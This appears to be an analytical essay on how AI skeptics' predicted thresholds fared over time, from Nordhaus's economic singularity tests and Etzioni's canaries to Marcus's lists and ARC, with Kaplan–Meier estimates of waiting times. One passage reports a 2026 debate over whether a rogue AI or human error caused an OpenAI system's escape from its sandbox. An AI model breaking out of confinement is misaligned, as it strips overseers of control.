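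These figures are above the recent average but well below 2.9%. It is doubtful that AI caused the improvement. Luck, in *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, looked at multifactor productivity, the part of growth left over after accounting for labor and capital. He found that slower growth in labor inputs could explain the whole measured pickup and left the contribution of technology slightly negative. The Nightly's *AI productivity boom stalls despite GDP growth and rising generative AI adoption* adds that tighter immigration policy has removed many workers from farming and construction, where productivity is relatively low, which can raise average output per worker without anyone working better. By either rule, AI has not yet met the threshold that people derived from Solow's remark.

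Computers in general may have met the productivity threshold earlier. Nordhaus (2015), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, found that productivity growth rose after 1990 until the mid-2000s and then declined. If computers caused that rise, they met the lenient version of the threshold within two decades of Solow's remark. A coder who requires a lasting increase would say that they didn't meet it.

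### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

Nordhaus set a much higher threshold. Some computer scientists expected rapid progress in computing to make the whole economy grow faster and faster, and he defined the singularity as the point at which growth passes 20% a year. He wrote that his paper was neither for nor against the idea. He wanted tests that economists could use to track the evidence over time.

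Everything depends, in his account, on how easily information can replace other things. Imagine an economy that produces information, with productivity growing at 20% a year, and handicrafts, growing at 1%. If s is the share of spending that goes to information, total growth is roughly

20% × s + 1% × (1 − s).

When s, the share of spending that goes to information, is 5%, growth is just under 2%. As information gets cheaper, people use more of it, and growth depends on whether they spend a larger or smaller share of their income on it. If information is a good substitute for handicrafts, s rises, and at 90% the economy grows by about 18% a year. If it is a poor substitute, s shrinks toward zero and growth falls toward 1%, however fast computers improve. Nordhaus observed that people cannot eat what their phones produce. The same reasoning applies to production, with machines in place of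 information and human labor in place of handicrafts.

He derived seven tests from this and applied them to American data. Stanford's Digital Economy Lab has updated some of the tests in *Tracking the economic singularity*, a tracker that builds on a later version of the paper. The right-hand column gives the tracker's July 2026 ratings.

| Sign of an approaching singularity | Nordhaus, 2015 | Stanford, 2026 |
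|---|---|---|
| Spending moves toward fast-improving industries | Negative | Not rated |
| Productivity growth speeds up | Negative | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income rises | Positive | Strong evidence |
| Capital goods get cheaper at an increasing rate | Negative | Not rated |
| Capital grows much faster than output | Negative | Dropped as ambiguous |
| Information capital becomes a larger share of all capital | Positive | Mild or strong, on three measures |
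| Wages grow faster | Negative | Not rated |

Even the positive results put the singularity a long way off in 2015. Nordhaus's simulations showed growth passing 20% once capital received about 80% of all income. Its share was then near 40% and had been rising by 0.47 percentage points a year since 2000, so at that rate the wait would be

(80 − 40) / 0.47 ≈ 85 years,

which gives the date of 2100 in his text. His summary rounds this up to 100 years. He called the projection primitive, and it would fail if AI made the share rise faster, which is exactly what believers in a singularity expect.

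Stanford's tracker rates two of its 12 indicators as strong evidence of transformation, four as mild and six as neutral. Its overall judgment is "no decisive evidence of transformation at present". The tracker compares recent figures with what one would expect if each series had stayed at its 2010 level, so a series that kept rising at its old pace can earn a strong rating. The lab says that both strong indicators are continuing historical upward trends, which fits Nordhaus's slow approach at least as well as a sudden change caused by AI.

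The capital share also depends on accounting choices. The Bureau of Labor Statistics includes taxes on production and imports when it calculates labor's share, but Haver Analytics argues that economists should leave them out because neither workers nor owners receive that money. Including them means that the recent surge in customs duties makes labor's official share look smaller. When Haver excluded these taxes, it found that the dramatic fall in labor's share that many people expect from AI "hasn't happened yet", as of early 2026.

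An early change is most likely to appear in investment. Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, report that the five largest American technology companies spent $380 billion on capital in 2025 and that forecasts for 2026 were about double that. They calculate that the companies risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. Such spending raises information capital's share whether or not the investment pays off, so this test could turn strongly positive just before a crash. Rising productivity would be stronger evidence, but the productivity measure in the tracker is still neutral.

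According to Nordhaus, Herbert Simon expected in 1965 that computers would be able to do anything a person can do, yet predicted only a "continuing, but not greatly accelerated, rise in productivity". Nordhaus thinks the two predictions conflict, because machines that could fully replace people would let the economy grow as fast as it could build more machines. Capable machines and ordinary growth can coexist, however, if machines can replace people at some jobs but remain poor substitutes at others. A growth threshold such as 20% a year, or the lower one in the 2026 bet between Moll and MacAskill, can therefore remain unmet long after machines have passed most thresholds for individual tasks.

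## What skeptics said after a threshold was crossed

Most thresholds for economic growth and household robots are still open, so the skeptics who set them have had little to respond to. Those who named chess, conversation or everyday reasoning have had to choose whether to respond. Enthusiasts tend to remember only the times skeptics moved the goalposts, so an auditor needs to sort the responses by rules that don't depend on whether the auditor likes them.

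### Coding a response

Suppose a skeptic wrote that no machine would ever transcribe a noisy conversation as well as a court stenographer, because the job takes understanding. If a machine then did it, the skeptic's next article could fall under any of five codes.

| Code | What the text must contain | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Concession | An admission that the claim was wrong | "I said never, and I was wrong." |
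| Reinterpretation | Acceptance of the result, with a new account of what the claim meant or the task measures | "Transcription turns out not to take understanding." |
| Replacement | A harder task in place of the old one | "Let it summarize the argument, and then I'll listen." |
| Denial | A reason why the machine did not do the named thing | "The stenographer got a worse recording." |
| Silence | No response, after a documented search | None |

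An article can receive several codes, for instance if it concedes the date and reinterprets the consequence. The coder should copy out the words that justify each code.

Silence is the easiest code to misuse, because a search can miss a response. The auditor should list the places searched and check that the skeptic went on writing about AI after the crossing. Bar-Hillel died in 1975, so he gets no code for translation.

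Skeptics are sometimes right to deny that a threshold was crossed, as when professional translators' judgments overturned Microsoft's 2018 claim of parity. They can also reasonably replace a threshold if they explain what the old test failed to measure, offer a new one that measures it better, and acknowledge that the old threshold was crossed. Their case is stronger if they raised the doubt before a machine passed, as some mathematicians had done about understanding. The new test also needs a pass mark, or people will have the same argument after the next success.

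### Etzioni's four canaries

Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, published a list of warning signs in *MIT Technology Review* in February 2020. He called them canaries, after the birds that warned coal miners of bad air. He explained in Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020) that he had grown tired of speculation about whether dangerous AI was five years or a century away, and wanted observable signs.

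Etzioni's list of canaries did not include games. He credited AlphaGo's victory to the people at DeepMind, who had framed the problem and designed the solution. He compared machine learning to baby penguins, which eat fish that their parents have caught and chewed. This explains why the first canary he proposed instead was a machine that could frame its own learning problems. The others were human-level driving, AI doctors and a substantive conversation with an assistant such as Amazon's Alexa.

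| Canary | Lenient version | Date | Strict version | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Framing learning problems | Proposes and runs machine learning experiments on a topic people choose | 2024 | Decides for itself what to learn | Unresolved |
| Driving | As safe as the average person on city streets | By 2025 | Anywhere a person can drive | Open |
| AI doctor | Conducts a typed consultation as well as a doctor | 2024 | Does a wide range of a doctor's work | Open |
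| Conversation | Any chatbot can discuss a rich topic | 2022 | Alexa can | 2025 |

The first date is for The AI Scientist, a system from the Japanese company Sakana AI that proposed experiments, wrote and ran the code, and drafted papers. People gave it a topic and some starter code. Etzioni's own example of human learning begins earlier, with a teenager who wants to drive to be independent of her parents. There is no agreed test for whether a machine has such a motive, so the strict version lacks a usable rule.

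The medical date is for AMIE, a Google system that specialists rated above primary-care doctors in typed consultations with actors. For conversation, the lenient date is the release of ChatGPT, less than three years after the article. In 2025, Amazon began offering a version of Alexa built on large language models.

Etzioni told Alexa that his trophy didn't fit into his carry-on because it was too large, and asked what to do. Alexa answered "I don't know that one." He wrote that when AI can't understand the word "it", it is hard to believe that AI is about to take over the world. But Facebook's RoBERTa had scored 90% on such puzzles in 2019, months before the article came out. Etzioni had tested a consumer product that was well behind the research. An auditor should test a claim about AI on the best system available.

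### Was there ample time?

Etzioni also predicted what would follow. If a canary collapsed, he wrote, people would still have "ample time" to build reliable off-switches and decide what AI must never do before machines reached human level. Let G be the number of years between the first collapse and human-level AI, and P the number of years that preparation takes. Waiting for the canary is safe only if

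G ≥ P.

He gave no figure for either. *Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence..."*, a post on the forum LessWrong, made this objection at the time. The post agreed that most of the canaries would be good signs, and therefore expected human-level AI to be close once they fell. It argued that preparation had to start earlier because it might take many years. Etzioni had introduced the canaries as signs that superintelligence was "indeed around the corner", which is hard to reconcile with having ample time to prepare.

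The LessWrong response compared Etzioni's advice to withholding money from public health agencies until a local epidemic had begun. The comparison held up well, since the Covid pandemic began weeks later. Etzioni had likened planning for improbable catastrophes to Pascal's wager, the argument that even a tiny chance of hell justifies believing in God. The post replied that human-level AI arriving soon was far more likely than a house fire, and that people insure against fires without needing Pascal's argument to justify it.

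On the lenient reading, the first canary threshold was crossed in November 2022. Machines still couldn't do all ordinary jobs in early December 2026, so G is at least about four years. Four years would be ample time for preparation that took two years, but far too short if it took ten.

Etzioni's later remarks suggest that the work is unfinished. In *Etzioni on AI*, Etzioni (2026) described a debate with Max Tegmark, an MIT professor whose book on superintelligence he had criticized in 2020. They disagreed about whether a rogue AI or human error caused an OpenAI system's breakout from its sandbox that summer. A sandbox exists to confine a program, so confinement failed on either account. Both men agreed that companies cannot regulate themselves and that AI systems should get only the access they need. Etzioni's prediction isn't refuted, because nobody knows how much of G remains. But nearly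 four years after the first collapse, people had not built reliable confinement.

In October 2020, after GPT-3 was out, Etzioni told Stanford HAI that the canaries had not fallen, and that he would begin a proper Turing test with the SAT, the American college entrance exam, including the essay questions. OpenAI reported in March 2023 that GPT-4 had scored 710 out of 800 in reading and writing and 700 in mathematics. The College Board had largely dropped the essay in 2021, so that part of his test is void. He had also asked for a coherent essay and humanlike mistakes, so high scores alone would not have satisfied him.

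By the end of 2023, Etzioni was calling the year "a wake-up call". In GeekWire's *NY Times vs Microsoft plus Oren Etzioni on AI in 2023*, he said he didn't think anyone had anticipated how quickly and dramatically AI would arrive as ChatGPT. He was most surprised by general tools "which you can talk to about anything", a capability very close to his fourth canary. An auditor can code these remarks as a concession about speed.

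Etzioni did not concede that AI had become an independent agent. At a 2023 forum, published as Technology Policy Institute's *AI*, he described it as a powerful tool without a will of its own. In GeekWire's *Agents, OpenAI, deepfakes, and the messy reality of the AI boom*, from early 2026, he still called AI agents "power tools" and complained that one request would save an hour and a half while a nearly identical one produced garbage. His tone on jobs, however, had changed. In 2020 he had assumed that warnings would lead to preparation, but in *The AI white collar displacement debate* he thought policy makers were focused on other things, and he expected major economic upheaval, though later than many people feared.

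### Choosing milestones by what depends on them

Etzioni chose his canaries by judgment and did not explain which abilities had to come before which. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) cited his article and proposed a method for choosing canaries. Researchers first ask experts what current systems cannot do, and turn each limitation into a milestone. A group of experts then draws a map, with an arrow from milestone A to milestone B wherever progress on A would allow progress on B. A good canary has many arrows leading out of it, or lies on the only route to something important.

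They preferred to ask people about their daily work. A machine learning researcher knows the limits of her methods, and a developmental psychologist knows the order in which children acquire abilities, but neither has expertise in predicting when human-level AI will arrive.

As an illustration, Cremer and Whittlestone took limitations from earlier interviews with 25 experts and drew the arrows themselves. On one path, handling abstract concepts leads to reasoning about things that cannot be seen, which leads to reasoning about causes. The three milestones that stood out were forming representations that separate the parts of an input so they can be recombined, having a flexible memory, and using concepts that aren't visible in a scene, such as number or intention.

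Unlike a bare list, such a map contains claims that events can test. If an arrow means that A is necessary for B, and machines do B without A, the arrow was wrong. But A is hard to observe. Language models have since become good at grammar and mathematics, both of which supposedly depended on the first milestone, separable representations. Either the models acquired these representations along the way or the arrow was wrong, and someone has to look inside the models to find out which. Etzioni's canaries are cruder but easier to observe, since people can see whether a car is driving itself.

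Cremer and Whittlestone also warned that a canary might not give ample time to respond, because reaching it could lead to very rapid progress on the milestones after it. They suggested adding estimates of the delays between milestones to the map. They preferred watching too many milestones to watching too few, because a false alarm usually does less harm than a missed warning.

### Marcus's lists

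Gary Marcus responded to several generations of language models. In January 2020 he published simple questions that GPT-2 got wrong. He concluded that its knowledge was "superficial and unreliable" despite enormous amounts of training data, and that it was time to consider investing in different approaches.

GPT-3, with about a hundred times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), came out a few months later. Marcus and Ernest Davis tested it on problems of everyday reasoning. In one, a thirsty person with a bad cold has poured a teaspoon of grape juice into a glass of cranberry juice. GPT-3 continued the story by having the person drink it and die. *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (Davis and Marcus, 2022) gives the full results of 157 runs on about 80 examples, with 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers. Davis and Marcus deserve credit for publishing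 the successes, since a list of failures alone would not have shown that the model got 45% right.

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *My Bet* (2022) that larger models would fix the kinds of mistakes GPT-3 made. He retried six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed, and a newer version got four clearly right. In 2023, *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reported that GPT-4 solved 15 of Marcus's problems that GPT-3 had gotten wrong.

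GPT-4 solved all 15 examples it was given. Davis and Marcus ran almost every example at two settings, so their 70 failed runs imply at least 35 or so failed examples. If the 15 came from that set, they were less than half of it. A reader of *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* suspected that OpenAI had put the published questions into the training data. Someone else reworded a couple of them and GPT-4 did just as well, which is reassuring, but a couple of questions is a very small sample.

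Alexander described a cycle in which critics find a trivial task that a model fails, argue that the task requires true intelligence, and find a slightly less trivial one when the next model succeeds. In *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, Marcus cheerfully admitted to having a shtick and said that Davis shared it. In *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, he objected to Alexander's portrayal of him as saying that the failures "prove" that purely statistical AI is a dead end.

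Marcus's essay on GPT-2, as quoted in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, supports him on this. It calls the results "a clear sign that it is time to consider investing in different approaches". Later successes can't contradict advice to consider other approaches. But the advice rested on failures that a larger model of much the same kind later fixed, so those failures were poor evidence about the limits of the approach. Alexander's position was also modest. He thought GPT had not shown whether statistical AI could do everything the brain does.

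When GPT-4 appeared, Marcus complained that OpenAI had disclosed so little about it that nobody could explain its successes or predict its failures. This criticism is better than any of the lists because solving old items doesn't refute it. To test it, somebody could write 80 new examples by the same method for each new model, ask people to predict which ones the model will fail, and publish the failure rate and the accuracy of the predictions.

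Benjamin Todd's *Gary Marcus now saying AI can't do things it can already do* reviews Marcus's lists from 2020 onward and argues that a more recent one named things that models could already do. If so, those items were never thresholds, and an auditor should leave them out instead of recording a waiting time of zero. In 2022, Marcus made predictions that are much easier to score when he offered Elon Musk a bet on five things that AI would not do by 2029, including working as a competent cook in an arbitrary kitchen.

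### ARC and its successors

From the start, François Chollet's program allowed for the possibility of a better test. His 2019 paper introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of puzzles made of colored grids. A typical puzzle shows three pairs of grids, and the same unstated rule turns the first grid of each pair into the second. The solver has to infer the rule and apply it to a new grid.

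Chollet wrote that no existing machine learning technique seemed able to approach the ARC test. He thought a program that matched people on it could learn from a few demonstrations to do many tasks that normally take humanlike fluid intelligence, the ability to handle unfamiliar problems. He also listed the test's weaknesses, including that nobody had yet established its validity.

| Version | Date | System | Score |
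|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Winner of a public contest | About 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3, limited computing | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | o3, with 172 times as much computing | 87.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | Best models at release | Under 5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Best models at release | Under 1% |

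A prize contest set the pass mark at 85%. OpenAI's o3 beat that in the more expensive run but was not eligible, because entries had to run offline on limited hardware. By the first estimate the cheaper run cost about $20 a puzzle, which puts the other at roughly

172 × $20 = $3,440

a puzzle, and the organizers later raised their estimates about tenfold. Chollet reckoned that a person would do one for about $5. A skeptic who cares whether machines can solve the puzzles at all should accept December 2024 as the crossing, after five years. One who cares about efficiency, as Chollet does, has grounds for a later date. Gemini's score on the harder second version cost only about $14 a puzzle.

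Chollet called o3's result a surprising and important advance, and told people to revise their intuitions about AI. But he also wrote that "Passing ARC-AGI does not equate to achieving AGI", since o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. This caveat is consistent with his 2019 paper, in which he treated a pass as evidence of something less than general intelligence, although adding "AGI" to the test's name in 2024 had suggested that a pass would mean more.

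Chollet's replacement meets most of the conditions for a reasonable one. He and his colleagues explained what was wrong with the first version two weeks before o3's score came out. The entries in the 2020 contest had together solved 49% of the hidden puzzles, many by brute-force search, so a large part of the test did not require the ability he wanted to measure. He also correctly predicted that o3 would score under 30% on the second version.

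ARC-AGI-3 is a bigger change. It consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the goal as well as the rules. Much stronger models have come out since its release, so the score in the table may be out of date.

Chollet has also said he will accept that AGI has arrived once it is impossible to devise tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. Few skeptics offer a criterion this explicit, but, as with Dreyfus's sentence about games, a single remaining puzzle would leave it unmet. An auditor could make it usable by measuring how long AI systems take to do well on each new version of his benchmark. They took five years to reach 85% on the first version and eleven months to come within half a point of that score on the second.

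### Davis on Hofstadter, and Hofstadter on himself

On chess, both Hofstadter and a defender, Davis, responded. Davis accepted that Hofstadter's prediction about chess programs had failed, but judged that "in a deeper sense" the first Deep Blue match proved Hofstadter "profoundly right" about the power of abstraction.

An auditor should record this as Davis's reinterpretation and not credit or blame Hofstadter for it. Davis admits that the prediction failed, but he exempted the deeper claim in advance, so no later chess result could count against it. He also recalled finding the prediction far-fetched in 1979, though he wondered whether hindsight was deceiving him. The auditor should leave the recollection out for that reason.

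Hofstadter told *The New York Times* in February 1996, "I used to think chess required thought. Now, I realize it doesn't." He compared playing chess without thought to flying without flapping one's wings. He conceded an error about chess but protected his view of thought, so the remark receives two codes.

He held that view for a long time. In June 2022 he published nonsense questions that he and a colleague had put to GPT-3. Asked when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, it answered October 2016. Steven Pinker, the Harvard psychologist, was more impressed that year. He admitted that large networks had refuted his intuitions about what they could do, but denied that extrapolating text amounted to using language, which he said is about expressing and perceiving intentions. He added that no one was using GPT-3 to answer email or write a legal brief.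 Like Dreyfus's remark about amateur chess, this described the situation at the time, and it soon stopped being true of language models.

Hofstadter changed his mind within about a year. In an interview with the game designer Amy Jo Kim in mid-2023, he described how traumatic it was when "core beliefs about the world start collapsing". He had always thought machines could match human intelligence in principle, but so far in the future that he didn't worry. He now expected them to surpass people soon. He named the achievements that had worn down his confidence: chess, then Go, translation, answers to hard questions and even poetry.

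Hofstadter's concession is probably as full as any the audit will find, and he made it before his own conditions were met. No translation engine had produced the witty novel in rhymed verse that he had asked for in 2018. He changed his mind because so many other thresholds had been crossed so quickly. He did not become an admirer, though. That July he wrote in *The Atlantic* about an essay that GPT-4 had composed in his voice, explaining why he had written *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and he found nothing of himself in it.

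## Calculating how many thresholds were crossed and how fast

The pace at which AI crossed the thresholds changed Hofstadter's mind more than any single crossing did. An auditor can roughly measure that pace by putting the verdicts from all the cases into one table.

### The claims side by side

Each cell gives the year of crossing and, in brackets, the waiting time in years. A plus sign means the claim was still open in December 2026, so the wait is at least the number shown. Waiting times are differences between calendar years, so Dreyfus's strict chess threshold is listed as 32 years, although only 31 full years had passed.

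| Author and year | Task | Expectation | Lenient reading | Strict reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | Choose the right "pen" in new sentences | Never | 2019 (59) | 2023 (63) |
| Bar-Hillel, 1960 | Translate like a professional | Never | 2018 (56) | 2025 (65) |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Chess | Only to a small extent | 1967 (2) | 1997 (32) |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Go | Only to a small extent | 2008 (43) | 2016 (51) |
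| Dreyfus, 1965 | Riddles | Never, on a digital computer | 2011 (46) | Probably by 2026 (61) |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Translation | Never, on a digital computer | By 2016 (51) | 2025 (60) |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Distorted patterns | Never, on a digital computer | By 2016 (51) | 2021 (56) |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Patterns in noise | Only to a small extent | Already met | 2021 (56) |
| Dreyfus, 1965 | Theorems in undecidable mathematics | Only to a small extent | Already met | By 2026 (61) |
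| Hofstadter, 1979 | Beat anyone at chess | Only with general intelligence | 1997 (18) | 1997 (18) |
| Hofstadter, 1979 | Write beautiful music | Only with humanlike emotions | 1997 (18) | Open (47+) |
| Hut and a New York Times reporter, 1997 | Beat a human champion at Go | Perhaps a century | 2016 (19) | 2016 (19) |
| Kapor, 2002 | Pass the Turing test | Not by 2029 | 2025 (23) | Open (24+) |
| Levy and Murnane, 2004 | Drive in traffic | No date | By 2023 (19) | Open (22+) |
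| Nilsson, 2005 | Do ordinary human jobs | No date | Open (21+) | Open (21+) |
| Elson and colleagues, 2007 | Tell cats from dogs (Asirra) | Only with a major advance | 2008 (1) | 2014 (7) |
| Wozniak, 2007 | Make coffee in an unfamiliar house | Never | Open (19+) | Open (19+) |
| Levesque, 2011 | Winograd schemas | No date | 2019 (8) | 2019 (8) |
| Karpathy, 2012 | Explain a funny photograph | Very far away | 2023 (11) | Open (14+) |
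| Hofstadter, 2018 | Translate with understanding | Extremely far away | By 2023 (5) | Open (8+) |
| Chollet, 2019 | ARC puzzles | No date | 2024 (5) | 2026 (7) |
| Etzioni, 2020 | Frame learning problems | No date | 2024 (4) | Unresolved |
| Etzioni, 2020 | Drive like a person | No date | By 2025 (5) | Open (6+) |
| Etzioni, 2020 | Work as a doctor | No date | 2024 (4) | Open (6+) |
| Etzioni, 2020 | Hold a real conversation | No date | 2022 (2) | 2025 (5) |
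| *Not counted:* Armer's critics, 1960 | Prove Fermat's last theorem | No date | Void | Void |
| *Not counted:* Brooks, 2018 | Eight dated predictions | Not before a given year | 7 held, 1 missed | 7 held, 1 open |

Some of these entries required a further judgment. Bar-Hillel's lenient wait for professional translation starts in 1962, when he wrote that machines would never approach it. Nilsson's and Wozniak's claims stay open in both columns because neither has a dated success on any reading. Wozniak's claim is included only because other researchers later turned his coffee example into a test for AGI. Chollet's strict date is when Gemini nearly passed the second version of ARC at low cost, but a coder who required the cost to match a person's would leave the entry open.

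### The share crossed

The lenient column excludes two of Dreyfus's entries because machines had already met their lenient versions before he published. Machines have crossed 21 of the remaining 23 claims, or 91%. The strict column excludes Etzioni's first canary because it lacks a usable strict rule, and machines have crossed 15 of the remaining 24 claims, or 63%.

With so few claims, chance alone could move these shares a good deal. A common way to express this is the Wilson interval, which for x crossings among n claims gives an approximate 95% range of

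(x + 1.92) / (n + 3.84) ± 1.96 / (n + 3.84) × √(x(n − x)/n + 0.96).

On the lenient reading this is

22.92 / 26.84 ± 0.073 × √2.79 = 0.85 ± 0.12,

or 73% to 98%. The strict range is 43% to 79%.

These intervals are valid only if the claims were sampled at random, but the table is a selection of well-known cases. No formula can correct for forgotten claims. If nineteen of those were still open, including them would lower the lenient share to half (21 of 42).

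The strict share also depends on translation, which accounts for two of the fifteen crossings. Tom Kocmi, who helped run the 2025 evaluation used to date both, told the trade outlet Slator that claims of human parity are unreliable. He noted that the human translators work under fatigue and time pressure and are not allowed to correct a machine's draft. A call for entries to a WMT (2025) terminology task describes general translation between major languages as nearly human, but translation of scientific, financial and legal texts as far from solved. Bar-Hillel mostly had scientific texts in mind. If an auditor counts both translation thresholds as uncrossed, the strict share falls to 13 of 24, or 54%.

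### Why an undated "never" can only lose

Counting only the claims that events have settled biases the result against the skeptics, because most of these claims could not have been settled in their favor by now. In the lenient column, all 21 settled claims are defeats. A single good program was enough to refute Bar-Hillel's 1960 "never" about the toy box, but even a thousand years of failure would not have proved it. The same is true of claims with no date. Kapor's claim is unusual because it has a deadline, so he can win outright at the end of 2029.

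Brooks put dates on his predictions, and seven of the eight that have been resolved were correct. He may well be a better forecaster than Dreyfus, but the comparison can't establish this, because Brooks chose a form of prediction that can be confirmed once enough time has passed.

A fairer way to judge the others is to suppose that each had written "not within ten years". As ten-year forecasts, these claims were mostly right. Of the 17 claims in the lenient column that are at least ten years old, 14 held for ten years. The exceptions are Dreyfus on amateur chess, the cat and dog photographs and the Winograd schemas. On strict readings, 17 of 19 held. The lenient record is weaker over twenty years, with 8 of the 13 claims old enough to judge holding that long.

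### Waiting times when some claims are still open

Nilsson's employment test is 21 years old and unmet. Leaving it out of the average waiting time ignores how long it has gone unmet, and entering it as 21 treats it as if a machine passed it today. Statisticians call such a case censored, meaning that the full waiting time is unknown but must exceed 21 years. Medical researchers face the same problem with patients who are still alive when a study ends.

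The usual remedy is the method that Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. It estimates S(t), the share of claims that remain open more than t years after somebody made them:

S(t) = product of (1 − d/n),

with one factor for each waiting time up to t at which machines crossed something. Here d is the number of crossings at that waiting time and n is the number of claims that were still open and under observation just before it. An open claim counts in n for as long as it has lasted and then leaves, without ever counting as a crossing. For the lenient column the calculation goes as follows.

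| Waiting time t (years) | Still open, n | Crossings, d | 1 − d/n | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 | 1 | 22/23 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 22 | 2 | 20/22 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 20 | 2 | 18/20 | 0.78 |
| 5 | 18 | 3 | 15/18 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 15 | 1 | 14/15 | 0.61 |
| 11 | 14 | 1 | 13/14 | 0.57 |
| 18 | 13 | 2 | 11/13 | 0.48 |
| 19 | 11 | 2 | 9/11 | 0.39 |
| 23 | 7 | 1 | 6/7 | 0.34 |
| 43 | 6 | 1 | 5/6 | 0.28 |
| 46 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 0.22 |
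| 51 | 4 | 2 | 2/4 | 0.11 |
| 56 | 2 | 1 | 1/2 | 0.06 |
| 59 | 1 | 1 | 0/1 | 0 |

Nine claims remain after the crossings at 19 years, but n is 7 at 23 years because the coffee and employment claims have left the count by then. The median waiting time is the first t at which S(t) is 0.5 or less, which is 18 years. This estimate is loose, with an approximate 95% range of 5 to 43 years. S(t) ends at zero because machines crossed the longest-lasting claim in the column, so the final zero means little.

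The median of the 21 crossed claims alone is also 18 years, so the correction makes no difference here. That is because only two claims are open. It makes a large difference on strict readings of the thirteen claims set since 1997. Machines have crossed five of these, with a median wait of 7 years, and someone who looked only at those five would conclude that modern thresholds last less than a decade. With the eight open claims included, the calculation is

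12/13 × 8/10 × 7/8 × 4/5 = 0.52,

so more than half are estimated to outlast the longest wait among the five crossings, which was 19 years. The median has not been reached, and nobody can yet say what it is.

The median for all 24 strict claims is 56 years. Like the figure of 18, it mixes claims from very different times. Most of the short waits in the table belong to recent claims, and all the completed waits above 32 years belong to claims from the 1960s. The method treats these claims as if they had faced the same rate of progress.

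### Before and after 2012

The crossing rate deals with that problem more directly, because it can be worked out for each period separately. A natural place to divide the record is 2012, when a neural network won the leading image recognition contest by a wide margin. Bar-Hillel's "pen" claim then contributes 52 open years to the first period and 7 to the second. On lenient readings the totals are

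before 2012: 6 crossings / 370 years = 1.6% a year,
from 2012: 15 crossings / 120 years = 12.5% a year.

Machines crossed fifteen thresholds in the second period, but would have crossed about two at the first period's rate. When the thresholds are read strictly, the rate rose from 0.4% (2 / 520) to 6.0% (13 / 216).

Choosing 2012 with hindsight makes the rise look somewhat larger, and so do the vague dates. Two of Dreyfus's lenient entries are marked "by 2016". If machines had met both in 2010, the rates would be 2.2% and 11.6%, still a fivefold rise.

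The rise may have occurred because progress sped up or because skeptics began to set thresholds closer to what machines could already do. Someone writing in 2020 had seen chatbots and driverless prototypes, and would probably not have named amateur chess as a threshold. The second explanation can't apply to claims made before 2012, so those claims help to distinguish between the two.

| Claims open from 2012 | Lenient crossings | Strict crossings |
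|---|---|---|
| Set before 2012 | 8 in 84 years (9.5% a year) | 11 in 170 years (6.5% a year) |
| Set in 2012 or later | 7 in 36 years (19.4% a year) | 2 in 46 years (4.3% a year) |

The old claims alone account for most of the rise. Machines crossed them about six times as fast after 2012 as before, even though those still uncrossed by then were presumably harder than average. Faster progress must therefore explain much of the rise. Machines then crossed newer claims twice as fast as old ones on lenient readings, as expected if skeptics had moved closer to the frontier, but not on strict readings. This comparison relies on a cell with only two crossings, so neither result deserves much confidence.

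Robotics offers a cleaner test because researchers have measured difficulty and ability on the same scale. *How Much Has Embodied AI Progressed?* (Yang, Goh and colleagues, 2026) rates 44 robot-control programs and 212 test cases from four simulated benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. It uses the Elo system from chess, in which a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. New benchmarks got harder by about 370 points a year, while the average program gained about 170. Yet programs kept catching up with the benchmarks even as designers made them harder, and since June 2026 the best program has gained at a rate of about 730 points a year. However, benchmark designers are not skeptics, and four years of results from simulated robots are a narrow basis for a conclusion about AI as a whole.

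### Merging related claims

The claims also aren't independent, though the interval and waiting times above treat them as if they were. The 2019 Winograd result sets the crossing date for both Levesque's claim and Bar-Hillel's lenient "pen" claim, so one event counts twice. The 2025 translation scores also count twice, once for Bar-Hillel and once for Dreyfus.

A simple correction is to keep one claim for each kind of task. Chess, Go, translation, pictures, conversation, driving and everyday reasoning about sentences each have two or more entries, and merging the entries within each task leaves 14 claims on either reading. The auditor must choose which entry to keep, so the table below gives results for the earliest and for the latest.

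| Reading | Claims kept | Crossed | 95% range | Median wait | Rate before 2012 | Rate from 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | All | 21 of 23 | 73–98% | 18 years | 1.6% | 12.5% |
| Lenient | Earliest | 12 of 14 | 60–96% | 23 years | 1.4% | 9.8% |
| Lenient | Latest | 12 of 14 | 60–96% | 8 years | 2.7% | 12.0% |
| Strict | All | 15 of 24 | 43–79% | 56 years | 0.4% | 6.0% |
| Strict | Earliest | 8 of 14 | 33–79% | 61 years | 0.3% | 4.7% |
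| Strict | Latest | 7 of 14 | 27–73% | 61 years | 0.6% | 4.7% |

The median wait is close to useless as a single number. On lenient readings, it falls from 23 years to 8 merely because the auditor keeps Hofstadter's remark about chess instead of Dreyfus's, Karpathy's photograph instead of Dreyfus's distorted patterns, and so on. The crossing rate rises in every version, by about fourfold to eighteenfold. This merging is also incomplete, since nearly all the later crossings relied on neural networks.

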